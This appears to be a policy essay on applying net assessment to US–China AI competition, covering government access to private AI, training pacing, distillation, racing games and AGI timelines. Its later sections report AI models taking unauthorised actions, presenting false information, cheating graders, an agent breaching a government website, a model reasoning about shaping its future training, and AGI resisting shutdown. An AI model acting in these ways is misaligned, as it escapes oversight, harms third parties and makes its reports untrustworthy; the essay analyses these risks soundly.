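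The loss may have been smaller than it looks. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, losing the best supplier sets the military back by a few months of progress at most, plus the trouble of switching, which could still be serious in the middle of a war.

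A government can also have knowledge from an AI developer without using that developer's models. In December the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was urging the country to act on discoveries that came partly from Anthropic. About two months earlier, the Pentagon had won the right to keep Anthropic's models out of its systems.

### Setting the pace

During the Cold War, Washington could speed up a bomber programme by spending more or stop it by cancelling the order. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei presented it as the company's own decision. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For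 Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if every American company had paused for six weeks while Chinese companies carried on, the United States would have lost between an eighth and a quarter of its lead. But only one company paused, so if OpenAI or Google was close behind it, the national lead would hardly change, though a different company would hold it.

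The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) also argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the group thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Even a government with complete control of its own companies would control the pace of only one side in the balance an assessor is measuring.

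The US government has taken little control of privately developed AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei wants legislation that would go further, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

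For now, the American trend line depends on decisions by a few executives and boards. An assessor could study them much as Marshall's circle studied Soviet design bureaus. The assessor would want to know what security standard each company requires before it starts a training run, who inside the company can waive it, and how long investors would tolerate a delay.

### Keeping it from rivals

A rival can benefit from a model without stealing its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and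 Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

It is hard to say how much distillation has helped. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sets of sources have an interest in their answer. A useful test would be whether the gap widens after American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation.

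Companies can make a model harder to distil by letting fewer people use it, but the model then earns less and does less for the economy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks, and that in June it added another 150 organisations. Companies make most of this trade-off on the country's behalf, with their own revenue at stake, and the same is true of security against theft. If Anthropic had kept to its original training schedule, the next model's weights would have had weaker protection, and the United States would have shared the risk.

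The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall it. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024), Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this in China.

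By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so American companies can now also run Chinese models on American chips, though security agencies might worry about hidden flaws. An assessor should credit an open-weight model to everyone with the hardware and skill to run it. Its developer keeps a smaller advantage because it knows how to make the next one.

This link may be simplest to express as a delay. If Chinese developers can reproduce an American capability, by whatever means, eight months after it appears, the United States has at most eight months of exclusive use. How much that lead matters depends on what the United States could do with the capability in that time.

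### How firm are China's links?

Chinese law and policy give the state considerable leverage over private AI developers, which might lead an American analyst to assume that Beijing has none of Washington's difficulties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Since August 2023, developers of many public generative AI services have had to register them and pass a security assessment. The government also has a policy, called military-civil fusion, that aims to bring civilian technology into the armed forces.

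But officials can use a power to demand information only if they know what to ask for. The security assessments mostly cover political content and data, and may reveal little about whether a model can find flaws in encryption. So the state might know less about its companies' best systems than its legal powers suggest.

The Chinese army buys a good deal of AI on the market. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes with military ties were leading suppliers, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract reported no state ownership. The army's use of tenders suggests that it cannot simply command every company. But a Chinese company that publicly refused the army two kinds of use, as Anthropic refused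 the Pentagon, would probably be in much deeper trouble than Anthropic.

The Chinese state has mainly shown that it can slow companies down. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In 2025 the state pressed companies to give up Nvidia chips they wanted. Ordering a company to invent something is harder than ordering it to stop, so these cases are weak evidence that the state can do it.

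China's control over its privately developed AI looks weakest in keeping that AI from other countries. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American analysts can download and test the models. American analysts may therefore know more about the best public Chinese models than Chinese analysts know about the best American ones. Either government could still be wrong about what the other country's companies have not released.

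### Is this a new problem?

A defender of net assessment could reply that the method always covered industry. Marshall's original definition included how each side designs and buys its weapons, and American weapons came from private companies too. Assessors also have long experience of organisations that don't simply follow orders, since the Soviet design bureaus pursued their own aims even though the state owned them outright.

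This is a good answer to the objection that the method can't handle companies at all, but it works less well for the question of government access to what they make. American aircraft makers built bombers to the government's specifications, had no civilian customers for them, and handed them over to the Air Force, which could then fly them wherever it liked. AI companies develop models mainly for civilian customers and then let the government use them subject to conditions.

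The military also needs a supplier's cooperation after the sale. Kane and Chaudhry observe that generative models change constantly, so the old practice of testing a system once and then deploying it permanently is obsolete. The military will want each new version soon after it comes out, and if a supplier stops cooperating, the model it has will soon be out of date. Cold War assessors had to ask whether industry could produce enough, but seldom whether American companies would permit the use of what they had already delivered.

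### Could the government simply take it?

Governments can compel companies, and in an emergency they can take them over. The Wilson administration ran the American railways from the end of 1917 until 1920. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. But these powers have legal limits. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to avert a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure.

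Courts may give the government more latitude over AI. In April 2026, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the measures against Anthropic. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the dispute is a poor guide to nationalisation, because the Pentagon was refusing to use a company's product, which takes far less legal power than forcing the company to supply it.

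Taking over an AI company would also be worth less than taking over a railway. The government would get the current model, the computers and the offices, but it could not be sure of getting the next model, because researchers can resign. The current model might trail the frontier within months. If American companies are only 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, half a year of lawsuits and departures could use up most of the lead the takeover was meant to secure.

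The threat of compulsion still matters, since a company that expects to lose may agree to terms. An assessor should probably leave nationalisation out of the main estimate and examine it in a scenario, with an explicit guess at how long it would take and how many staff would stay.

### A discount for access

A balance could list what American companies have and then reduce it to what the government could direct. Clancy and Naugle (2026) offer a starting point in *AI Sovereignty*, which uses ratios between 0 and 1 to measure how much of a nation's AI power comes from sources under its own control. One ratio divides the nation's sovereign computing power by all the computing power it draws on. The other does the same for each generation of frontier models. They worry about dependence on foreigners, which they compare to flying from borrowed aircraft carriers when the owner can withdraw access.

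The same kind of ratio can describe a government's dependence on its own companies. For each company, the assessor estimates the share of its computing power that the government could direct to a given job within a set time. The assessor then multiplies each company's computing power by that share and adds the results to get the usable total. In this made-up example, the job is defending government networks, and the figures share arbitrary units.

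| | Owned | Usable within a month | Usable within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, which objects to the job | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Company B, which already has a contract | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Company C, willing but without a contract | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Blue total | 300 | 40 | 160 |
| Red total | 100 | 40 | 70 |

Blue owns three times as much as Red, but the two sides are level in the first month, and Blue leads by about 2.3 to 1 after a year. So Blue would do much better in a long crisis than in a short one and would gain a lot from arranging contracts in advance, neither of which can be seen from the "owned" column.

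The discount should apply only where the government needs to direct how private AI is used. A private model that helps a factory or a cancer laboratory benefits the country without any official's permission, so the economic and scientific rows of the balance should keep the full figures. Models should not be added together the way computing power is, because three similar models are not three times as good as one. The balance should count the best model the government may use for the job.

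The other links affect other parts of the balance. Poor knowledge of what companies have should widen the range around each estimate, since an undisclosed model could put the true figure well above the estimate. Control over pace affects the trend line. Leakage to rivals raises Red's figures without changing Blue's.

The shares would be rough guesses, and decimal places would make them look more accurate than they are. Marshall would have had little patience with a precise total built on them. Ranges would be more honest, with the evidence noted for each. That evidence could include contracts, which set out what a company has agreed to supply and what it has forbidden, and past disputes. The Pentagon went from being allowed nearly every use of Claude to ordering its removal in under two weeks, which suggests that no company's share should be treated as fixed.

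The best evidence might come from rehearsals. The government could ask several companies to shift a set amount of computing power to an agency's defence over a weekend, and time how long the shift takes.

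## Misaligned AI as a third party

Access, pace and leaks all change one side's position relative to the other's, but losing control of an AI system could ruin both sides at once. An assessor who only compares the two sides might miss that risk. Suppose American and Chinese developers both halve their safety testing to save time. Neither country gains on the other, but both run a greater risk of building a system that nobody can correct or stop.

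Other technologies have the same problem. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that deploying a new technology often brings private benefits and widely shared risks. A comparison of the two sides captures the benefits, because one side usually has more of them, but it doesn't capture a risk that falls equally on both. Nuclear war also threatened both sides, but people would have had to launch the missiles, whereas a misaligned AI could act without a human decision.

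### Beall's two races

In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Beall (2025) says the United States is in two AI races at once. One is the competition with China for economic and military supremacy, which he regards as familiar great-power politics. The other is the race toward AGI or superintelligence, which he describes as "humanity against time, against our own creations". He warns that "conflating these races invites catastrophe" and wants the United States to dominate the first without causing a disaster in the second.

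The same event can affect each race differently. Anthropic's six-week training delay may have slightly reduced the United States' lead over China. If the extra safety work succeeds, it makes a loss of control less likely, which is good for China as well.

But the two races use the same chips, companies and models, so no government can run them separately. Beall wants tighter export controls and much faster military adoption of AI, but also a treaty with China, because he thinks the AGI race "cannot be won with China—only survived". A Chinese negotiator might find it hard to believe that one government sincerely wanted both the competition and the treaty.

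The distinction also depends on how hard AGI is to control. It hardly matters who builds AGI first if nobody can control it, but if the first country to build it can also control it, being first could be very valuable, and the second race is partly a race between nations. Beall seems to accept this, since he expects governments to consider pre-emptive attacks if they fear a permanent disadvantage. An assessor therefore can't choose between the races without judging how likely humans are to keep control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) avoids that choice by putting the prevention of strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes.

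### Five problems, and which of them fit

Two months before Beall's talk was posted online, a Senate subcommittee heard a longer list from Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. The testimony then set out five problems:

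- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what makes countries powerful, for example by making forces easier to find or harder to hide. Adopting it well could matter more than inventing it first.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might guide people with little training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
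- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". In the extreme case it would resist being turned off.
- **Instability.** The pursuit of AGI might bring on the war that each country hoped to deter, partly because governments misjudge how close their rivals are.

Net assessment can handle most of the problems on this list with little change. Wonder weapons and systemic shifts concern one country's advantage over another, which a balance is designed to assess. Instability comes from each side reacting to what it thinks the other is doing, which the method already studies. Nonexperts belong to neither side, but an assessor can still compare how well each country would withstand them. Artificial entities are much harder to fit into the method, because neither government would command them and they might harm both.

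NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's argument, warns that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, a government that hurries to get a wonder weapon first has less time to check that its AI follows instructions.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, show the same tension in a table that rates the risks of four possible futures. If the US government runs a national project to win the race, they rate the risk of misuse as low, because fewer people could get hold of the technology, but the risks of war and loss of control as high. They rate loss of control as low only in a future where countries jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then use them. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which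 considers loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. A more optimistic analyst would rate the risks differently. Still, the table separates war, misuse and loss of control, which a single balance between the United States and China does not.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are made up. Blue and Red are dividing 100 points, which stand for everything they could gain from AI. Each can either be cautious, accepting delays for the sake of safety, or race. If people lose control of AI, both sides get zero. Each side's expected gain is therefore its share of the points multiplied by the chance that people stay in control.

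| | Risk of losing control | Blue expects | Red expects | Total | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 | 1:1 |
| Only Blue races (70:30 split) | 20% | 56 | 24 | 80 | 2.3:1 |
| Both race | 40% | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1:1 |

The balance is 1:1 whether both sides are cautious or both race, although racing lowers each side's expected share by 17.5 points. The ratio stays the same because the assessor multiplies both shares by the same chance of staying in control, which cancels out when one share is divided by the other. At a 99 percent risk of losing control, each side would expect half a point and the balance would still be 1:1.

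Both sides still have a reason to race. If Red is cautious, Blue gets 56 by racing and 47.5 by being cautious. If Red races, Blue gets 30 by racing and 24 by being cautious. Blue does better by racing in either case, and so does Red, so both race and get 30 each when they could have had 47.5 each by being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from this game, but Katzke and Futerman (2025) think the real contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could rely on the other to do so.

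A higher risk can make caution the better response to a rival that races. This happens once the risk when both race exceeds 52 percent. At 60 percent, for example, each racer expects only 20, whereas Blue gets 24 by being cautious while Red races. But Blue and Red would each still prefer to be the only one racing, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. If only one government believes the 60 percent figure, that government is more likely to back down.

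The risk created by a single racer matters too. Suppose the risk is again 40 percent when both race, but rises to 35 percent when only one does. Racing against a cautious rival then brings 45.5, less than the 47.5 from staying cautious, so neither side wants to race first. But if Blue expects Red to race, it will still race, since racing brings 30 and staying cautious brings only 19.5. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

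So fairly small changes in the risk estimates can decide whether racing makes sense. This is awkward for an assessor because nobody knows the real figures and experts disagree widely about them. A government that leaves the risk out in effect estimates it at zero. It would expect 50 points from either joint caution or a joint race, so racing would seem to have no downside.

The example assumes a fixed total, but racing might increase it by bringing new medicines and economic growth sooner. With a 40 percent risk, a joint race would have to produce about 158 points before each side could expect as much as it does from joint caution. The example also assumes that a loss of control hurts both sides equally. If the damage stayed in the country where it began, that country's position would worsen relative to its rival's, and an ordinary balance would show this.

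The simplest fix is to report the total next to the balance. Suppose Blue discovers a safety technique that cuts the risk from a joint race from 40 to 20 percent, and shares it with Red. Each side's expected score rises from 30 points to 40. The balance is still 1:1, so an assessor who reported only the balance would tell leaders that Blue had gained nothing by sharing.

### As an actor with aims

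The example quantifies the risk but leaves open what kind of thing a misaligned AI is. An assessor could treat it as an actor with aims, as a hazard, or as an unreliable agent inside each state. A good approach should give assessors warning signs to look for before a disaster and show leaders how they could respond.

Treating AI as an actor means giving it a column in the balance and a team in the war game. This fits Mitre's description of artificial entities and forces players to consider an opponent that isn't a government. The "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four times at RAND and describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025), is a partial precedent. Players formed a mock Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, and had to recommend a US government response. Such an exercise can show that nobody has a plan. In spoken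 remarks on the testimony, Mitre called for advance plans for both a loss of control and a Chinese technological surprise.

But assessors would have little to put in the AI's column. They often misread even Soviet aims, although the Soviet Union had a long history and published doctrine. An AGI that has escaped human control has no history yet. Assessors could question today's models about their aims, but training shapes their answers, so the answers are weak evidence. It is also unclear how many actors to count. A thousand copies of one model might behave as one actor or as a thousand, and some might work for Red and others for Blue.

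A war game could hide these gaps, because whoever played the AI would probably give it a master plan, just as players tend to run a government too coherently. The game would then show what a clever person would do in the AI's place. Treating the AI as an actor is therefore most useful in scenarios about what to do after a loss of control, and would be a poor basis for a ten-year trend.

### As a hazard

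An assessor could instead treat loss of control as an event with a probability and a level of harm, like a reactor accident or an epidemic. The worked example takes this approach, which avoids arguments about an AI's goals and directs leaders to familiar precautions such as inspections, reporting rules and emergency plans. It also suits a danger that both sides share, since rivals have often cooperated against disease.

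Accident statistics work best when there are many similar, independent accidents. There are no past losses of control over AGI from which to estimate a rate, and copies of the same model share the same flaws, so they could fail together. The failures may also not look like accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which reports on a September 2025 meeting of officials and experts, describes failures that could appear as "sustained patterns of behavior" instead of isolated errors. Such patterns might be hard to detect or reverse.

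Unlike a reactor, an AI model in training also changes its behaviour in response to how its inspectors reward it. A hazard rate measured under one training method may therefore be a poor guide to the rate under the next. Leaders need some estimate of the hazard, so an assessor should keep a row for it, but should give the estimate a wide range and state what it depends on.

### As an unreliable agent inside each state

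The most promising way to treat misaligned AI starts from net assessment's study of organisations. Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts on someone else's behalf and may not do quite what that person wants. The Soviet design bureaus were agents in this sense. An AI system that writes code for a company or sorts intelligence for an army also acts on someone's behalf. An assessor can ask what the system is rewarded for, who checks its work, and how long its mistakes go unnoticed.

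OpenAI began regular reporting on model misalignment on September 16, 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. A month later it had published 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Broadly, the models had taken unauthorised actions while trying to finish their tasks, and in some cases they had presented false information as real. One case involved a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models, so models used as checkers can be unreliable too.

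The delays are at least as informative as the behaviour. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and by Forlini's account months passed before OpenAI found or published them. In October OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had not noticed until August or September. A company can take two months to learn what its own systems did, and a government that relies on the company will learn even later.

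Forlini also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who sees reason to believe that OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program still rewards a cheat it fails to detect. Soviet factory managers often responded to quotas in a similar way, by meeting them only on paper. If Bengio is right, an assessor could learn a good deal about future misbehaviour by studying how companies score their models. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, so the older cases may overstate the present problem.

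An unreliable agent can also hurt the state it works in without any official having made a decision. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, rebuked OpenAI over its breach of a government health website and said the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). An American company's AI agent had offended an American ally, so the incident belongs under Blue's alliances in a balance, although no American official had chosen to test them.

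However, published cases are a bad basis for comparing the two sides. OpenAI's scheme is voluntary, and outsiders don't know how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. If Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, an assessor who counted incidents would rate Chinese AI as more reliable without good reason. The time between an incident and its discovery would be a better measure, if companies on both sides disclosed it.

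Checking AI agents' work also uses computing power. In the earlier made-up example on access, Blue and Red could each direct 40 units of computing power to defending government networks within a month. If Blue used a quarter of its units to check its agents' work, it would have 30 left for defense. If Red did no checking, it would appear to pull ahead, but only because it had accepted more risk. The assessor should therefore count checked and unchecked capacity separately.

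The comparison with design bureaus has limits. AI models change much faster than the bureaus did. Soviet bureaus did not also work for the United States, but companies and agencies in rival countries can use the same open-weight model and be exposed to the same flaw. Treating AI as an agent is also most useful for analyzing the period before a loss of control. Once nobody can correct the system, it is no longer anyone's agent, and the scenarios that treat it as an actor become more useful.

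### Do present systems have aims of their own?

A sceptic might object that present systems start a task, finish it and stop, and have no lasting aims that could make them a third party. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting took a similar view, describing frontier models as largely tools that depend on human direction and oversight. Models have since become better at working alone for long periods, but a model can work for a day on someone else's goal without having one of its own.

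The published incidents mostly fit the sceptic's view. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a 2026 essay, distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from giving that knowledge weight when acting. A model deep in a long task may be able to explain the harm it would cause and still give it little weight, which would be a kind of tunnel vision that requires no lasting aim.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its present actions might shape future models. This reasoning appeared in transcripts from standard tests that did not mention training, and nobody had prompted it. The model sometimes took these effects into account when deciding what to do. The sceptic's picture leaves out systems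 that reason beyond their immediate task in this way.

This still falls short of an AI with its own agenda. GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and the goals it seemed to be protecting were ones it assumed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from the model trying to earn reward during training. They worry that similar reasoning could help a future model preserve goals its developers did not intend.

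The sceptic's objection therefore counts against treating AI as a separate party in today's balance, but it barely weakens the case for treating it as an unreliable agent. The Soviet design bureaus distorted what the state built without any plan to overthrow it. AI can also be a hazard without having aims. The evidence comes from both sides of the competition, since OpenAI is American and GLM-5.3 is Chinese, so neither government can safely assume that only its rival has the problem.

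An assessor could say in advance what would justify treating AI as an actor in the main balance. The clearest sign would be an aim that developers had not intended and that persisted across many tasks and successive versions of a model. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers need to look for such tendencies throughout training, not only in the finished model. A government that sees models only shortly before release would therefore have to rely on companies to look for these tendencies and report what they found.

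## Diagnosis when the date of AGI decides the outcome

Net assessors usually advise leaders without predicting when events will happen, and Marshall had good reasons to prefer this. In a 1959 RAND paper, he and the economist William Meckling compared early estimates for new weapons with the actual results. Development commonly took a third to a half longer than planners had first expected, even though these were single projects that engineers were already working on. The turning point of a rivalry is harder to date because it depends on what both governments do, and a government may change course after reading the prediction.

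A diagnosis can be useful without a date. Bracken writes that several net assessments in the 1980s pointed to Asia as a likely area of competition, although the only immediate security problem there was on the Korean peninsula. The assessors had noticed that Asian countries were acquiring longer-range weapons, a trend readers could act on without knowing when the trouble would start.

The long horizon also helped, because assessors who looked twenty to thirty years ahead could misdate most developments by five years without giving worse advice. If Marshall was right that the Soviet military took far more of the country's output than the CIA believed, a prolonged competition would hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States, whether the strain became unbearable in 1985 or in 1995. Assessors also had time to write another assessment if the first was wrong.

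### Who is ahead depends on the date

An error of a few years in estimating the date of AGI could reverse the advice. In the skeleton balance, the United States leads in computing capacity, while China leads in electricity and industrial robots.

If AGI arrives in 2028, most of the chips that matter will be ones that companies have already installed or ordered, and American companies have most of those. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and the analyst Dylan Patel discuss how two American companies could soon control most of the world's usable compute. These two companies earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid other buyers.

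If AGI arrives in 2045, today's chips will have been scrapped by then, and the ability to build power stations and factories will matter more. In 2024 China added about 350 gigawatts more generating capacity than the United States did. If that continued, the difference in added capacity would reach 700 gigawatts after two years and 3,500 after ten, although much of it would be solar power, which doesn't run all day. An assessor could therefore read the same table as favouring the United States if AGI comes early and China if it comes late.

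### The forecasts in late 2026

Informed people disagree about the date of AGI by more than twenty years. The latest dates come from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), surveyed in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

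The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Allowing for the possibility that AGI doesn't come this century lowers the experts' 25 percent chance by 2039 to about 20 percent.

The researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. In November, he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo put it above 50. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what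 we should do next*, reports that the two did not consider this a huge difference, since either figure is high enough to warrant a serious plan.

Patel had revised his own view two weeks earlier. Previously that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Kokotajlo's group revised its forecasts at about the same time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

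Definitions explain some of the spread. Full automation, if it includes physical work, is harder than outperforming professionals at desk work, so Erdil expects faster progress than the ten-year difference from the panel suggests. Timing also matters, since the panel answered half a year before the evidence that changed the forecast of Kokotajlo's group.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, with superforecasters and the general public furthest off, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it's hard to say by how much, because someone could underestimate how fast models improve over 18 months and still be right that replacing professionals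 takes decades.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The evidence that most changed the views of Kokotajlo's group was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

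The main published measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of doing the calculation gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

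METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. AI's share may matter more for the date of AGI than the doubling does. A company that speeds up by hiring has to keep hiring to speed up further, but if AI is causing the speedup, each better model can help build the next one sooner.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' labour to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on algorithms as well as training compute, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Labour has to speed up even more, because researchers also need compute to test ideas. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally,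 the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The two figures are close, but Cotra's rests on rough assumptions, and people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted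 the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access would not have settled everything.

Anthropic made the redactions because publishing the evidence on AI research could bring the date of AGI forward. This concern has no close equivalent in a Cold War balance, since an analyst could publish a count of Soviet tanks without helping anyone build tanks.

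### A choice that turns on the date

The figures in this example are made up. A government can afford only one of two programmes. The slow one builds power stations and trains engineers. It is worth 100 if AGI comes after 2035 and nothing if it comes earlier. The fast one protects existing data centres and gets current models into government agencies. It is worth 60 if AGI comes before 2035 and 20 otherwise.

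Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes before 2035. The slow programme has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*). The fast one has an expected value of 60*p* + 20 × (1 − *p*), or 20 + 40*p*. The two are equal when 140*p* = 80, which makes *p* about 57 percent.

| Chance of AGI before 2035 | Slow programme | Fast programme |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 28 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 |
| 57% | 43 | 43 |
| 80% | 20 | 52 |

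The panel's forecast implies a chance below 20 percent, and Erdil's implies one between about 20 and 50 percent. The slow programme is the better choice under both forecasts. If that were true of every credible forecast, an assessor could stop at diagnosis, because the choice would not depend on whether 2040 or 2050 was the better guess.

Patel and Kokotajlo's group are almost certainly above 57 percent, which favours the fast programme. Credible estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, so diagnosis fails here. An assessor who reports only that the United States leads in compute and China in electricity has left out the likely date of AGI, which decides the choice. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help much, because the answer depends on how much weight each forecaster gets.

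In this example, a better forecast would be worth more at 57 percent than at 20 percent. At 57 percent, either programme has an expected value of 43. A government that knew the date in advance would always pick the right programme and could expect 77, a gain of 34. At 20 percent, the same knowledge would raise the expected value from 80 to 92, a gain of only 12.

The threshold is only as reliable as the payoff estimates. If the slow programme still had a payoff of 20 when AGI came early, the threshold would move to 67 percent. Even so, an assessor who can't forecast the date can usefully tell leaders roughly how likely early AGI would have to be before they should change programmes. Leaders then have to form their own view of the date, and they will want help.

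### Indicators agreed in advance

People who disagree about the date of AGI may still agree on what would change their minds. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what acceleration and social effects they would predict under several hypothetical conditions. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but an assessor could use the same format. For instance, officials might agree to move money from the slow programme to the fast one if an outside evaluator found that AI had tripled the pace of research at two companies.

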